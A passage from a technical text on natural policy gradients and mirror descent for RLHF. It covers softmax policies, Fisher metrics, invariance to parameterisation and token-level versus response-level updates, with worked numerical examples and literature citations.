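The last column equals the advantages minus 0.25, so both produce the same policy, and we can use the advantages, (−0.25, 0.25, 0.75), as the natural direction. The ordinary gradient raises the second and third logits equally, whereas the natural gradient raises the third by 0.5 more than the second per unit of η, which equals the difference in their rewards.

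The factor π_i in the ordinary gradient is responsible. Raising the logit of a rare response changes its probability only slightly, since ∂π_i/∂θ_i = π_i(1 − π_i), and so adds little expected reward. The same change also produces little KL divergence, which is scaled by the same factor π_i(1 − π_i), but the ordinary gradient reflects only the effect on reward. The natural gradient accounts for both effects, and the factor cancels.

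For small steps in the example, the ordinary gradient direction needs 1.2 times as much KL as the natural one for the same gain in expected reward. The difference grows a little with larger steps. One natural step with η = 0.5 raises expected reward to 0.311. An ordinary step needs a learning rate of about 1.75 to reach the same reward. It produces the policy (0.503, 0.373, 0.124), whose divergence from π_ref is 0.0193, compared with 0.0156 for the natural step. Most of the probability that the ordinary step takes from the worst response goes to the mediocre one.

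A 20% saving is modest, but the example has no very rare responses. If the starting policy is (0.6, 0.399, 0.001) instead, the ordinary gradient raises the second logit about 150 times as much as the third, whereas the natural gradient raises the third 2.7 times as much as the second. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) traces the slow progress of ordinary softmax policy gradients to this situation, in which the best action has a probability close to zero. The correction requires knowing the rare response's advantage, which in practice means having sampled that response.

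Kakade proved that, for softmax policies with logits linear in features (which include the tabular case), an infinitely long natural gradient step puts all probability on the actions with the highest estimated value. An infinitely long ordinary gradient step is guaranteed only to choose actions that are better than average. From π_ref, the natural step ends at (0, 0, 1), while the ordinary step ends at (0, 0.75, 0.25) because the second and third logits rise by the same amount, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities at 3 to 1.

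Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to F keeps it invertible but can partly undo the correction. F approaches zero as a policy becomes deterministic, so Kakade added about 10⁻³ times the identity at every step of his simulations. For a tabular softmax policy, adding λ to the diagonal changes the natural direction for logit i to (u_i − c) · π_i/(π_i + λ), where c is the same for all responses. With λ = 10⁻³, the last factor is about a thousandth for a response of probability 10⁻⁶, so its logit hardly moves, much as under the ordinary gradient.

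### Several decision steps

When a policy makes a sequence of choices, the frequency of each state enters both the gradient and the Fisher matrix. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ < 1. For a softmax table with one logit per state and action, the gradient for the logit of action a in state s is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

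and the block of F that belongs to state s is d(s) · (diag(π_s) − π_sπ_sᵀ), where π_s is the vector of action probabilities in that state. Different states share no logits, so F has no other entries. The pseudo-inverse divides by d(s) and by the probabilities, which leaves the advantage. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the result in this form:

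π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(η A_k(s, a)/(1 − γ))

This update uses advantages instead of rewards, and it doesn't depend on the distribution of starting states as long as the policy can reach every state from some start. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears only because the visits are normalised to sum to one. Language models usually generate a finite response with no discount. For undiscounted problems, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the update without that factor, as multiplicative weights on the action values Q_k.

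In RLHF the starting states are the prompts. Under an ordinary gradient, a prompt that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the gradient, so a tabular policy's logits for that prompt move slowly. An exact natural step moves them as far as if that prompt were the only one. A prompt missing from the current batch has neither a gradient nor a Fisher block, so its logits do not change. The same cancellation applies to token sequences, so a prefix that the model reaches once in a million responses receives as large an update as the first token if their advantages are equal.

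Kakade built a two-state problem to show how much this can matter. In each state the policy either stays or crosses to the other. It starts by spending 80% of its time in state i and 20% in state j, and staying in j gives more reward in the long run. The ordinary gradient weights each state's update by the time spent there, so the policy learns to stay in i faster than it learns to stay in j. This reduces the time spent in j and slows learning there further. The share of time in j fell to about 10⁻⁷ before the policy escaped this plateau. The natural gradient reached the optimum about 10⁷ times sooner. Kakade integrated the exact gradients numerically, so the plateau came from the weighting and not from sampling noise.

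Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, derive the update for an objective with an entropy bonus of weight τ:

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)^(1−ητ/(1−γ)) · exp(η Q_k(s, a)/(1 − γ))

Here Q_k includes the entropy bonuses of later steps but not of the current one. The result carries over to RLHF because a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a change to the reward:

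E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r + β log π_ref] − β E_π[log π]

Adding β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward for each token, setting τ = β and removing the discount gives

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a|s)^(ηβ) · exp(η Q_k(s, a))

which is the linearised mirror-descent step applied at every prefix. Cen and colleagues also plot both gradients on a one-step problem with three actions and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the natural gradient takes a visibly more direct path to the optimum.

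The corresponding mirror-descent problem penalises Σ_s d_k(s) KL(π_s‖π_(k,s)), the sum of the KL divergences in each state, weighted by how often the current policy visits that state. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) calls the method only a variant of mirror descent, because it was not known whether this penalty is a Bregman divergence. Within a single step the weights d_k(s) are fixed, so the penalty is the Bregman divergence of a weighted negative entropy. But the weights change with π_k, so no single function h generates the penalty at every step. This does not affect the update, because the same weights multiply the linear term and cancel in each state.

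### Logits and probabilities as dual coordinates

The two methods agree because of a general fact about exponential families. The distributions in such a family are proportional to h(y) exp⟨θ, T(y)⟩ for fixed functions h and T, and the family has two natural sets of coordinates, the parameters θ and the averages of T(y). If T(y) = e_y, the parameters are the logits and the averages are the probabilities.

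The gradients of two conjugate convex functions map between the logits θ and the probabilities π. The first function, G(θ) = log Σ_z exp(θ_z), has gradient π and Hessian diag(π) − ππᵀ, which is the Fisher matrix. The second is negative entropy, whose gradient, the mirror map log π + 1, gives the logits up to an additive constant.

Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013), in *The information geometry of mirror descent*, prove that mirror descent in one set of coordinates is natural gradient ascent or descent in the dual set. Here, mirror descent on the probabilities with negative entropy satisfies θ_(k+1) = θ_k + η∇_π J, up to a constant. The chain rule gives ∇_θ J = F∇_π J, so ∇_π J = F†∇_θ J, again up to a constant, and the update is a natural gradient step in θ. Nielsen (2020), in *A note on the natural gradient*, states that the natural gradient in one set of coordinates is the ordinary gradient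 in the other. The ordinary gradient of expected reward with respect to the probabilities is the reward vector, so the natural gradient step adds rewards to logits.

Their theorem assumes an invertible change of coordinates and no constraints. *DeGroot-Friedkin Map in Opinion Dynamics is Mirror Descent* (2018) points out that with constraints, mirror descent generally corresponds to a natural gradient step followed by a projection. Probabilities must sum to one, but we can remove this constraint by fixing the first logit at zero and keeping only the probabilities of the second and third responses as free coordinates. The Fisher matrix at π_ref then has rows (0.21, −0.03) and (−0.03, 0.09), which is invertible, and the gradient is (0.075, 0.075). The natural gradient is (0.5, 1), the rewards of the two responses relative to the first. We don't need a pseudo-inverse, and the step gives the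 same policy as before.

Raskutti and Mukherjee point out that mirror descent takes the same step as a natural gradient using only first derivatives, without building or inverting a matrix. For a tabular policy, the update takes one multiplication per response and a normalisation. This shortcut depends on having a free logit for every response, so a policy with shared weights still needs the matrix.

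### Finite and infinitesimal steps

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2014) proves that, for any model, every natural gradient step with matrix F_k is a mirror-descent step for the function ½θᵀF_kθ. This holds for steps of any size. However, the function changes at every step and its divergence is only the quadratic approximation of KL, so the theorem does not imply multiplicative weights. Duality gives a stronger result, in which the function is negative entropy throughout the run and the penalty is the exact KL divergence. The natural gradient makes two approximations that mirror descent does not use, linearising J in the logits and replacing KL with a quadratic, but for a tabular softmax their effects cancel exactly.

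They do not cancel in every coordinate system. Taken on the probabilities, the natural gradient step for expected reward is

π_(k+1) = π_k + η π_k A_k

where the products are taken response by response. The vector added to the probabilities is the ordinary gradient with respect to the logits, as duality requires. This too is a mirror-descent step, but on the logits and with KL(π_k‖π) as the penalty, so the order of the arguments has changed. At η = 0.05 the result from π_ref is within 0.0001 of multiplicative weights for every response. At η = 0.5 it is (0.525, 0.3375, 0.1375) against (0.522, 0.335, 0.143). At η = 4 it is (0, 0.6, 0.4) against (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), and beyond that the first probability becomes negative. Both Nielsen and Raskutti and Mukherjee warn that finite natural gradient steps can leave the set of permitted parameters. Logits avoid the problem because any real number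 is a valid logit.

*Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) explains that natural gradient and mirror descent give nearly the same update for small steps because both approximate the same continuous path, the gradient flow. Along this path, the policy always moves in the natural gradient direction. The natural gradient method takes each step in a straight line along the current direction, while mirror descent updates part of the geometry during the step. When the objective is expected reward alone, the flow adds ηr to the logits in time η, so multiplicative weights follows the path exactly for any step size.

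With a KL penalty, the natural gradient direction changes during the step, so no finite update follows the flow exactly. Over time η, the flow multiplies the difference between log π and log π* by e^(−ηβ), up to a constant shared by all responses. The natural gradient step and the linearised update both multiply it by 1 − ηβ, and the exact-penalty update multiplies it by 1/(1 + ηβ). These three factors agree to first order in ηβ. At ηβ = 0.25, the flow's factor is 0.779, between 0.75 for the natural gradient and linearised updates and 0.8 for the exact-penalty update.

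For finite steps, the update also depends on whether the free logits belong to whole responses or single tokens. Without a penalty, the response-level update multiplies a token's probability, before normalising, by the average of exp(ηr) over π_k's completions of the response. The token-level update multiplies it by exp(ηQ_k), where Q_k is the average reward over those completions. If a token leads to rewards of 0 and 1 equally often, the factors are 1.32 and 1.28 at η = 0.5, but 4.19 and 2.72 at η = 2, so the response-level step favours tokens with uncertain outcomes more strongly. The two updates coincide for infinitesimal steps, because either table of logits can represent every distribution that gives every response positive probability, and the natural gradient direction does not depend on which table we use.

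For general policies, Kakade proved only that a natural gradient step multiplies each action's probability by 1 + ηf(s, a), with an error of order η². Here f is the least-squares fit to the action values by a linear combination of the scores. In a tabular policy, the fit is exact and f is the advantage. When responses share weights, the fit generally has an error that a smaller step does not remove.

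## Checking whether an update depends on the parameterisation

At η = 4, a natural gradient step on the logits and one on the probabilities gave very different policies, even though both started from π_ref with the same rewards and only the coordinates differed. An update is invariant to the parameterisation if, from the same starting policy, it gives the same next policy in any two coordinate systems for the same set of policies.

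Thomas, Dann and Brunskill (2017), in *Decoupling Learning Rules from Representations*, separate the choice of what a system can represent from the choice of how to store it. They fitted a normal distribution to 100,000 samples by taking gradient steps on the likelihood, using the mean and σ^k, a power of the standard deviation, as parameters. Every k allows the same distributions, but the paths to the best fit differed widely. With σ⁴, the fit was still far from the best after 200,000 iterations. Researchers call an update invariant, or covariant, if it does not depend on the parameterisation.

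### Ordinary gradient: rescaling the logits

Suppose a program stores φ = θ/c instead of the logits θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to φ is c times the gradient with respect to θ. A step with learning rate α therefore changes φ by αc∇_θJ, and multiplying by c to recover the logits gives a change of αc²∇_θJ. At π_ref in the three-response example, ∇_θJ is (−0.15, 0.075, 0.075), and with α = 1 the results are:

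| c | Change in the logits θ | Next policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.038, 0.019, 0.019) | (0.586, 0.310, 0.103) |
| 1 | (−0.15, 0.075, 0.075) | (0.545, 0.341, 0.114) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.379, 0.466, 0.155) |
| 10 | (−15, 7.5, 7.5) | (0.000, 0.750, 0.250) |

A learning rate of α/c² would undo the rescaling, so anyone who tunes α separately for each model may never notice the dependence. An uneven rescaling can change the direction of the update, which no learning rate can undo. If the program stores half of the third logit and leaves the other two alone, the logits change by (−0.15, 0.075, 0.3). The third response then becomes more likely relative to the second, whereas the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1 in every row of the table.

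Language models allow the same rescaling. Doubling the final feature vector and halving the output matrix leaves every probability unchanged, but an ordinary gradient step on the output matrix then changes the logits four times as much as before.

### Natural gradient: exact for linear changes, first-order for the rest

Let θ = ζ(φ) be any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and let M be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂θ_i/∂φ_j. The chain rule gives the score in the new coordinates as Mᵀ∇_θ log π. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the score with itself, so

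F′ = E_π[Mᵀ ∇_θ log π (∇_θ log π)ᵀ M] = MᵀFM

The gradient becomes Mᵀ∇_θJ. If F is invertible, the natural gradient step in φ is

d′ = η(MᵀFM)⁻¹Mᵀ∇_θJ = ηM⁻¹F⁻¹∇_θJ

To first order, this changes θ by Md′ = ηF⁻¹∇_θJ, which is the natural gradient step taken directly in θ. If ζ is linear, or linear plus a constant, the first-order calculation is exact, so the two programs produce the same policy after every step, at any η. This covers both rescalings above.

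If ζ is nonlinear, ζ(φ + d′) differs from θ + Md′. For a small example, fix the first logit at zero and store the odds of the other two responses relative to the first, π_2/π_1 = 0.5 and π_3/π_1 = 0.167. These are the exponentials of the logits. The natural gradient step on the logits multiplies the odds by exp(ηr), where r is the reward relative to the first response, while the step on the odds multiplies them by 1 + ηr. The two factors agree to first order in η. If the program stores odds relative to the third response instead, the relative rewards are −1 and −0.5, and the error has the opposite sign:

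| η | Step on the logits | Step on odds relative to response 1 | Step on odds relative to response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.592, 0.304, 0.104) | (0.593, 0.304, 0.104) | (0.592, 0.304, 0.104) |
| 0.5 | (0.522, 0.335, 0.143) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | (0.480, 0.360, 0.160) |
| 4 | (0.072, 0.268, 0.660) | (0.300, 0.450, 0.250) | outside the permitted range |

Reducing η from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the difference between the first two methods to about a hundredth of its original size, as expected of a second-order error. At η = 4, the last method would need negative odds.

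Martens (2014) proves in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that, in general, the discrepancy in θ after one step is at most the error of the linear approximation to ζ, which grows with the curvature of ζ and the square of the step length. Over a whole run, the discrepancy vanishes if ζ is affine or as the step size goes to zero. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) explains the discrepancy using differential equations. The continuous natural gradient path is the same in all coordinates, but the usual algorithm approximates it with forward Euler steps, which are straight lines, and a line that is straight in one coordinate system can be curved in another.

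The first work to examine this for policies was probably *Covariant Policy Search* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2003), which is closer to robotics than to language. It used the distribution over whole paths that a stochastic controller generates to define a metric on the controller's parameters. For a language model, a path is a complete response. The paper's ascent rule greatly outperformed non-covariant rules on some problems. Thomas and colleagues report that Bagnell and Schneider also noticed that a natural gradient method did not behave covariantly in practice, which they attributed to large steps.

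Thomas and colleagues looked for an update whose second-order effect on the model would also be independent of the parameterisation. They found only the trivial update, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They prove that no other such update exists for one class of models with a single parameter, and conjecture that the same holds much more widely.

### The exact KL-penalised step

The exact-penalty step does not depend on the parameterisation, because it chooses a policy first and parameters afterwards. It maximises expected reward minus the KL penalties to π_ref and π_k, and none of these terms depends on how θ encodes the policy. Two programs with the same set of policies and the same π_k therefore solve the same problem and get the same policy at any given step size. In the example with β = 0, the solution at η = 0.5 is (0.522, 0.335, 0.143) whether the program stores logits, half-logits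 or odds. This also holds when the network can represent only some distributions, as long as the maximiser within that set is unique and the program finds it.

The linearised mirror-descent step is invariant too. It approximates J_β, but always in the probabilities, so the way the network stores its policy has no effect on the approximation. (A step that penalises each token choice separately solves a different subproblem, so its different answer is no failure of invariance.)

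Thomas and colleagues remark that fully covariant update rules exist but tend to be computationally impractical. For language models, the obstacle is the sum over all responses. A program that approximates the maximiser with a few gradient steps on the weights depends on the parameterisation again, because the weights determine both the path it takes and the policy at which it stops. Running the inner optimisation for longer reduces this dependence if two programs with different parameterisations approach the same maximiser.

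### Redundant parameters

The invariance argument above assumed that F is invertible. This fails even for a table of logits, and large networks have many more redundant directions. The pseudo-inverse F† then gives the possible step with the smallest Euclidean length in parameter space. That length depends on the parameterisation, so using F† seems to bring back the dependence that the Fisher matrix removed.

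van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, show that the step in parameter space does depend on the coordinates, while its first-order effect on the model does not. One of their models depends only on the sum of two parameters. In the original coordinates the pseudo-inverse gives the direction (3, 3). If the program stores half of the first parameter, the direction translates back to (4.8, 1.2). Both change the sum by 6.

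The three-response table behaves the same way. At π_ref, the pseudo-inverse gives logit changes of (−0.5, 0, 0.5) per unit of η. If the program stores half of the third logit, the changes become (−0.333, 0.167, 0.667). Every entry is larger by 0.167, which the softmax ignores, so the next policy is identical at every η. The match is exact only because the redundancy is linear. In a deep network, parameter updates with the same first-order effect can still lead to different policies after a finite step.

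The theorem requires both parameterisations to span the same first-order directions at the current policy. van Oostrum and colleagues give the example of a curve that crosses itself. Two parameter values map to the crossing point, but a small change to either one moves along only one of the two branches, so the natural gradients differ. The change of coordinates θ = φ³ also fails at φ = 0, where the derivative is zero and a step in φ does not move θ to first order. If the non-singular part of the model is a smooth manifold, the points on it where a parameterisation does not span all the directions form a set of measure zero.

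### What Chentsov's theorem justifies

Invariance to the parameterisation cannot be the reason for choosing F, because many other matrices also pass the test B′ = MᵀBM. Martens shows that the test holds for any average of matrices JᵀAJ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and the weighting A does not depend on the parameterisation. This includes the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the observed training targets instead of samples from the model. The matrix that expresses squared Euclidean distance between probability vectors in terms of the parameters also passes. The Hessian generally fails when ζ is nonlinear, because the change of parameters adds a term, the gradient multiplied by the second derivatives of ζ.

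Chentsov's theorem adds a stronger requirement based on sufficient statistics. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps everything in the data that helps distinguish between a model's distributions. Suppose the third response comes with a trailing space 70% of the time, whatever the policy. The space carries no information about which policy produced the response, so a measure of distance between policies should give the same result whether or not we record it.

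For a small change δ in the probabilities, the Fisher metric gives the squared length Σ δ_i²/π_i, which equals dᵀFd for the corresponding change d in the logits. Splitting the third response replaces its term by

(0.7δ_3)²/(0.7π_3) + (0.3δ_3)²/(0.3π_3) = δ_3²/π_3

so the length is unchanged. Ordinary squared distance replaces δ_3² by 0.49δ_3² + 0.09δ_3² = 0.58δ_3², so recording an irrelevant space makes the same change of policy look smaller. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates Chentsov's result for finite sets of outcomes with positive probabilities. If we define a metric for every such set and require invariance under all sufficient statistics, the only possibility is the Fisher metric multiplied by a positive constant.

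Chentsov's theorem is a good reason to measure small policy changes with F, but it fixes F only up to a constant factor, so it does not determine η. It also covers only infinitesimal changes, so it gives no reason to prefer KL to the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities and has the same second-order approximation up to scale. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, choose Hellinger over KL as a loss for training language models because the two behave differently when distributions overlap little.

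The theorem's invariance requirement applies to metrics defined on all models at once. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, points out that some versions of the theorem leave open whether an individual model, such as a particular network, has another natural metric. For exponential families, he considers invariance under all sufficient statistics arguably too strong a requirement, and finds it more natural to require invariance only under the canonical statistics, the functions T(y) that define the family. The theorem also cannot imply that the natural gradient learns fast, because it doesn't involve the rewards or the objective.

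### What breaks invariance in practice

Damping replaces F by F + λI to make the inverse stable. In new coordinates φ, with θ = Mφ, the program uses MᵀFM + λI, but an invariant update would need MᵀFM + λMᵀM. For λ > 0, these are equal only if M is a rotation or reflection. Storing φ = θ/c has the same effect on the logits as dividing λ by c². At π_ref, damping with λ = 0.1 reduces the third logit's lead over the second from 0.5 to 0.229 per unit of η. With the same λ, the lead is 0.396 if the program stores half-logits (c = 2) and 0.063 if it stores doubled logits (c = 0.5).

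Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, train networks to sample objects in proportion to a reward. They distinguish damping from the pseudo-inverse, which solves the original singular system exactly when a solution exists. They also bound the error from replacing F with an approximation. The bound measures distance from the damped direction, so a small error does not remove the dependence on the parameterisation that damping introduced.

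A diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of F. Its update is unaffected by rescaling each parameter separately, but changes when new coordinates mix parameters. At π_ref, dividing each logit's gradient by its diagonal entry raises the third logit by 1.458 more than the first per unit of η. If we fix the first logit at zero and repeat the calculation with the other two, the difference is 0.833. The full matrix gives 1 in both cases. An approximation that keeps one block of F per layer gives the same update under any linear change of coordinates within a layer, but not when a new coordinate combines weights from different layers. Jukić and Titov use K-FAC, a damped, layer-by-layer approximation, because the full matrix is infeasible at the scale of a language model. Their update therefore depends on the parameterisation through both the damping and the layer-by-layer approximation.

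Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Storing the logits divided by c multiplies all gradients by c, which leaves this ratio unchanged apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator. The stored parameters therefore move as far as before, and the logits move c times as far. On its first step from π_ref, Adam changes the three logits by −α, α and α, because that step depends only on the signs of the gradient. Storing half of the third logit makes that logit change by 2α instead.

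Gradient clipping shortens the gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold, and the norm depends on the coordinates. It is 0.18 at π_ref for ordinary logits but 1.84 when the program stores a tenth of each logit, so a threshold of 1 affects only the second program. (PPO's clipping of importance ratios is a different operation that involves only probabilities.)

| Update | Effect on the logits of storing θ/2 instead of θ |
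|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | step 4 times as long |
| Ordinary gradient, clipped in both programs | step twice as long |
| Adam | step about twice as long |
| Damped natural gradient | same as a quarter of the damping |
| Natural gradient, diagonal or full | none |
| Exact KL-penalised step | none |

A simple check for a working implementation, based on the table, is to double the final features and halve the output matrix, then train both this model and the original for one step on the same batch with the same settings. If their next-token probabilities then differ by more than rounding error, the update depends on the parameterisation. Agreement does not prove that the update is independent of it, since a diagonal approximation passes this check and fails others.

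An estimate F̂ computed from samples transforms as MᵀF̂M, just like the exact matrix, so even a noisy F̂ gives a first-order invariant step if it is invertible. With fewer samples than parameters, F̂ is not invertible. Some of its null directions then change the policy, for instance on responses that were not sampled, so the steps that the pseudo-inverse chooses among are no longer equivalent. Damping makes F̂ invertible but introduces the dependence on parameterisation described earlier.

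Freezing layers, training a small adapter or tying two parameters together changes the set of policies the model can represent. This creates a new optimisation problem, so no update rule can be expected to return the same policy. Suppose the second and third logits must always rise by the same amount. The natural gradient then raises both by 0.625 per unit of η, the average of their relative rewards 0.5 and 1 weighted by 0.3 and 0.1. With η = 0.5, the next policy is (0.523, 0.358, 0.119). The tabular result, (0.522, 0.335, 0.143), is outside the restricted set. A difference between the results of full fine-tuning and adapter training is therefore not evidence that the update rule depends on the parameterisation.

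### Does invariance make an update good?

An update can be independent of the parameterisation and still be a poor one. Making no update is invariant, and so is stepping against the natural gradient, which lowers the objective. Pajarinen, Thai and colleagues (2019), in *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search*, found that standard natural gradient updates can also reduce a policy's entropy on the wrong schedule and make it converge too early, and they added an explicit bound on the loss of entropy. van Oostrum and colleagues call it an open problem whether the efficiency of natural gradient methods comes from their invariance, though they cite work in support. There is also theoretical evidence that invariance is not always needed. Martens shows that, in a quadratic model of supervised learning, averaging the iterates of plain stochastic gradient descent gives nearly the same long-run speed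 as the natural gradient if the model can fit the data's distribution. A suitable preconditioning matrix instead improves the part of the error that depends on the starting point, which may matter more in a short run.

The objection is correct, and the case for an update has to rest on the objective as well. For the exact-penalty step on whole responses, that part of the case is short. The current policy π_k is one of the candidates in the maximisation and has no divergence from itself, so the maximiser must satisfy

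J_β(π_(k+1)) ≥ J_β(π_k) + (1/η) KL(π_(k+1)‖π_k)

The step never lowers J_β, whatever the value of η. Because the step is invariant, this holds with the same η for every way of storing the same policies. An ordinary gradient step also raises the objective if α is small enough, but how small depends on the coordinates. In the first table, α = 1 at c = 10 has the same effect as α = 100 at c = 1. Ordinary gradient ascent can still do well in some coordinates, and it is the same as natural gradient ascent if F is the identity matrix. But a learning rate tuned in those coordinates gives little guidance for a model that stores the same policies differently.

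## Natural-gradient steps for token-by-token models with shared weights

A language model chooses one token at a time, using the same weights in every context. The natural gradient is still well defined for such a model, but updating tokens separately changes the result of a large step, and sharing weights restricts the changes that any step can make.

### The KL chain rule and the token-level Fisher matrix

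Write s_t for the prefix at position t, meaning the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the response. Token log-probabilities add up, so the log-ratio of two policies is a sum over tokens:

log(π(y|x) / π′(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|s_t) / π′(y_t|s_t))

Averaging over responses from π turns each term into a KL divergence between next-token distributions:

KL(π‖π′) = Σ_t E_(s_t∼π)[KL(π(·|s_t)‖π′(·|s_t))]

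This chain rule is exact for any two models that write token by token. The prefixes come from the policy in the first argument, which matters in practice. The exact mirror-descent step penalises KL(π_(k+1)‖π_k), so its prefixes come from a policy that has not yet written anything. Wang, Tjuatja and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient (NPG)*, a set of lecture notes, limit KL(π_k‖π) instead, which a program can estimate from responses that the current policy has already written. The two orders agree to second order for small steps. (The notes leave out the factor ½ in their quadratic approximation.)

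The Fisher matrix divides among tokens in the same way. Let ψ_t = ∇ log π(y_t|s_t) be the score of one token. The score of the response is the sum of the ψ_t, so F contains the terms E[ψ_tψ_tᵀ] and the cross terms E[ψ_tψ_uᵀ]. Take t < u and fix the prefix s_u. This fixes ψ_t, while ψ_u averages to zero over the next token because the token probabilities sum to one. Every cross term is therefore zero, and

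F = Σ_t E[ψ_tψ_tᵀ] = Σ_s ρ(s) F_s

ρ(s) is the probability that a response begins with prefix s, and F_s is the Fisher matrix of the next-token distribution after s. The result is exact for any differentiable network, with or without shared weights.

Prefixes where the model is nearly certain contribute little to this sum. With free next-token logits, the diagonal entries of F_s add up to 1 − Σp², which is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when one token has a probability of 99%. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) concludes that distributions with higher entropy carry more Fisher information, which is true as a rule of thumb. An exception is a distribution that gives 0.8 to one token and splits the rest equally among a thousand others. Its entropy is 1.88, well above the 0.69 of two equally likely tokens, but its diagonal sum is only 0.36. The paper then makes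 advantages proportional to the Fisher information of a response, which is nearly the reverse of a natural gradient, where the gradient is multiplied by the inverse of F.

### Large steps on tokens and on whole responses

For example, a model could write two tokens, where the first is a or b with probability 0.5 each. After a, the second token earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After b, the reward is always 0.5. Therefore a and b both have an action value Q_k of 0.5.

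With a free logit for every choice of token, the natural gradient step depends on the first token only through Q_k, which is the same for a and b, so P(a) stays at 0.5 for any step size. The response-level update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr). With η = 2, responses starting with a have a total weight of 0.25e² + 0.25 ≈ 2.097 and those starting with b have 0.5e ≈ 1.359, so P(a) rises to 0.607.

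| η | P(a) after the token-level step | P(a) after the response-level step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.790 |

Between η = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the shift grows by a factor of about 25, as expected of a second-order difference. The token-level step scores a first token by its mean future reward, while the response-level step scores it by the log-mean-exponential:

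(1/η) log E[exp(ηr)] = E[r] + (η/2) Var(r) + terms of order η²

The averages run over the current policy's completions. At η = 2 this score is 0.717 after a and 0.5 after b.

The extra 0.217 comes from the second token. By the value-gap identity, the log-mean-exponential is the maximum of expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence, taken over all distributions for the rest of the response. After a, both updates raise the probability of the rewarded second token from 0.5 to 0.881, with a KL divergence of 0.328, which gives 0.881 − 0.328/2 = 0.717. The response-level step therefore uses the value of a after the second token has improved, while the token-level step uses its value under the current policy.

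The chain rule gives each step's total divergence from π_k. The token-level step leaves the first token's distribution unchanged, so its divergence is 0.5 · 0.328 = 0.164, and it raises expected reward from 0.5 to 0.690. The response-level step has a divergence of 0.023 + 0.607 · 0.328 = 0.222 and raises expected reward to 0.731. Expected reward minus half the divergence is 0.608 for the token-level step and 0.620 for the response-level step. The response-level step must score higher because it is the exact maximiser of this objective.

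Taking many small steps nearly removes the difference between token-level and response-level updates. After one token-level step, Q_k(a) exceeds Q_k(b), so the next step raises P(a). Twenty token-level steps with η = 0.1 bring P(a) to 0.602, close to the 0.607 from a single response-level step with η = 2. Theories that give each response its own logit therefore describe a tabular token model accurately only when steps are small.

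### The natural gradient as a least-squares fit

Separate logits also let each prefix change without affecting any other, which no working language model allows. Tomihari shows that when an ordinary gradient step trains on one response, part of its effect on another prefix is proportional to the inner product of the two feature vectors that feed the output matrix. These vectors tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that if the inner products are never negative, this part of the update favours the same token at every other prefix. Rewarding a token in one context then makes it more likely in unrelated contexts too, unless changes in the earlier layers compensate.

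A natural gradient step takes these side effects into account across all the prefixes the policy visits. The clearest way to see how is to look for the parameter change w whose effect on log-probabilities best matches the advantages:

min_w E_π[(w · ∇ log π − A)²]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

E_π[∇ log π (∇ log π)ᵀ] w = E_π[A ∇ log π], or Fw = ∇J

Every minimiser therefore solves the natural gradient equation, and F†∇J is the shortest solution. With a KL penalty to π_ref, the advantage for the adjusted reward replaces A. Agarwal and colleagues call this regression compatible function approximation, a term from earlier work by Sutton and others, because its features are the policy's own scores. The natural gradient step follows the fitted advantages w · ∇ log π and leaves out any part of the true advantages that the scores cannot express.

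We can run the regression on whole responses or on single tokens. The labels and residuals differ, but F and ∇J are the same, so both regressions have the same solutions w. Token-level and response-level steps therefore also agree to first order in η for networks with shared weights.

The three-response example shows how a restricted model distorts the advantages. Suppose, as before, that the second and third logits must rise together. The only available score at π_ref is then (−0.4, 0.6, 0.6), and the best fit multiplies it by 0.625, which replaces the true advantages (−0.25, 0.25, 0.75) with (−0.25, 0.375, 0.375). This halves the best response's advantage and increases the mediocre one's.

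Because the regression weights each response by its probability under the current policy, the fit is worst on responses the policy rarely gives. Its mean squared error is 0.019 under π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 0.054 under the KL-regularised optimum, and 0.141 under a policy that always gives the third response. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "transfer error" for the error measured under the policy one hopes to match. This error can be large even when the average error over the training batch is small.

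### What remains for softmax linear policies and for neural networks

In a softmax linear policy, π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)) for fixed features φ, and the score is φ minus its average under π. Adding ηw to θ changes each logit by exactly ηw · φ, so

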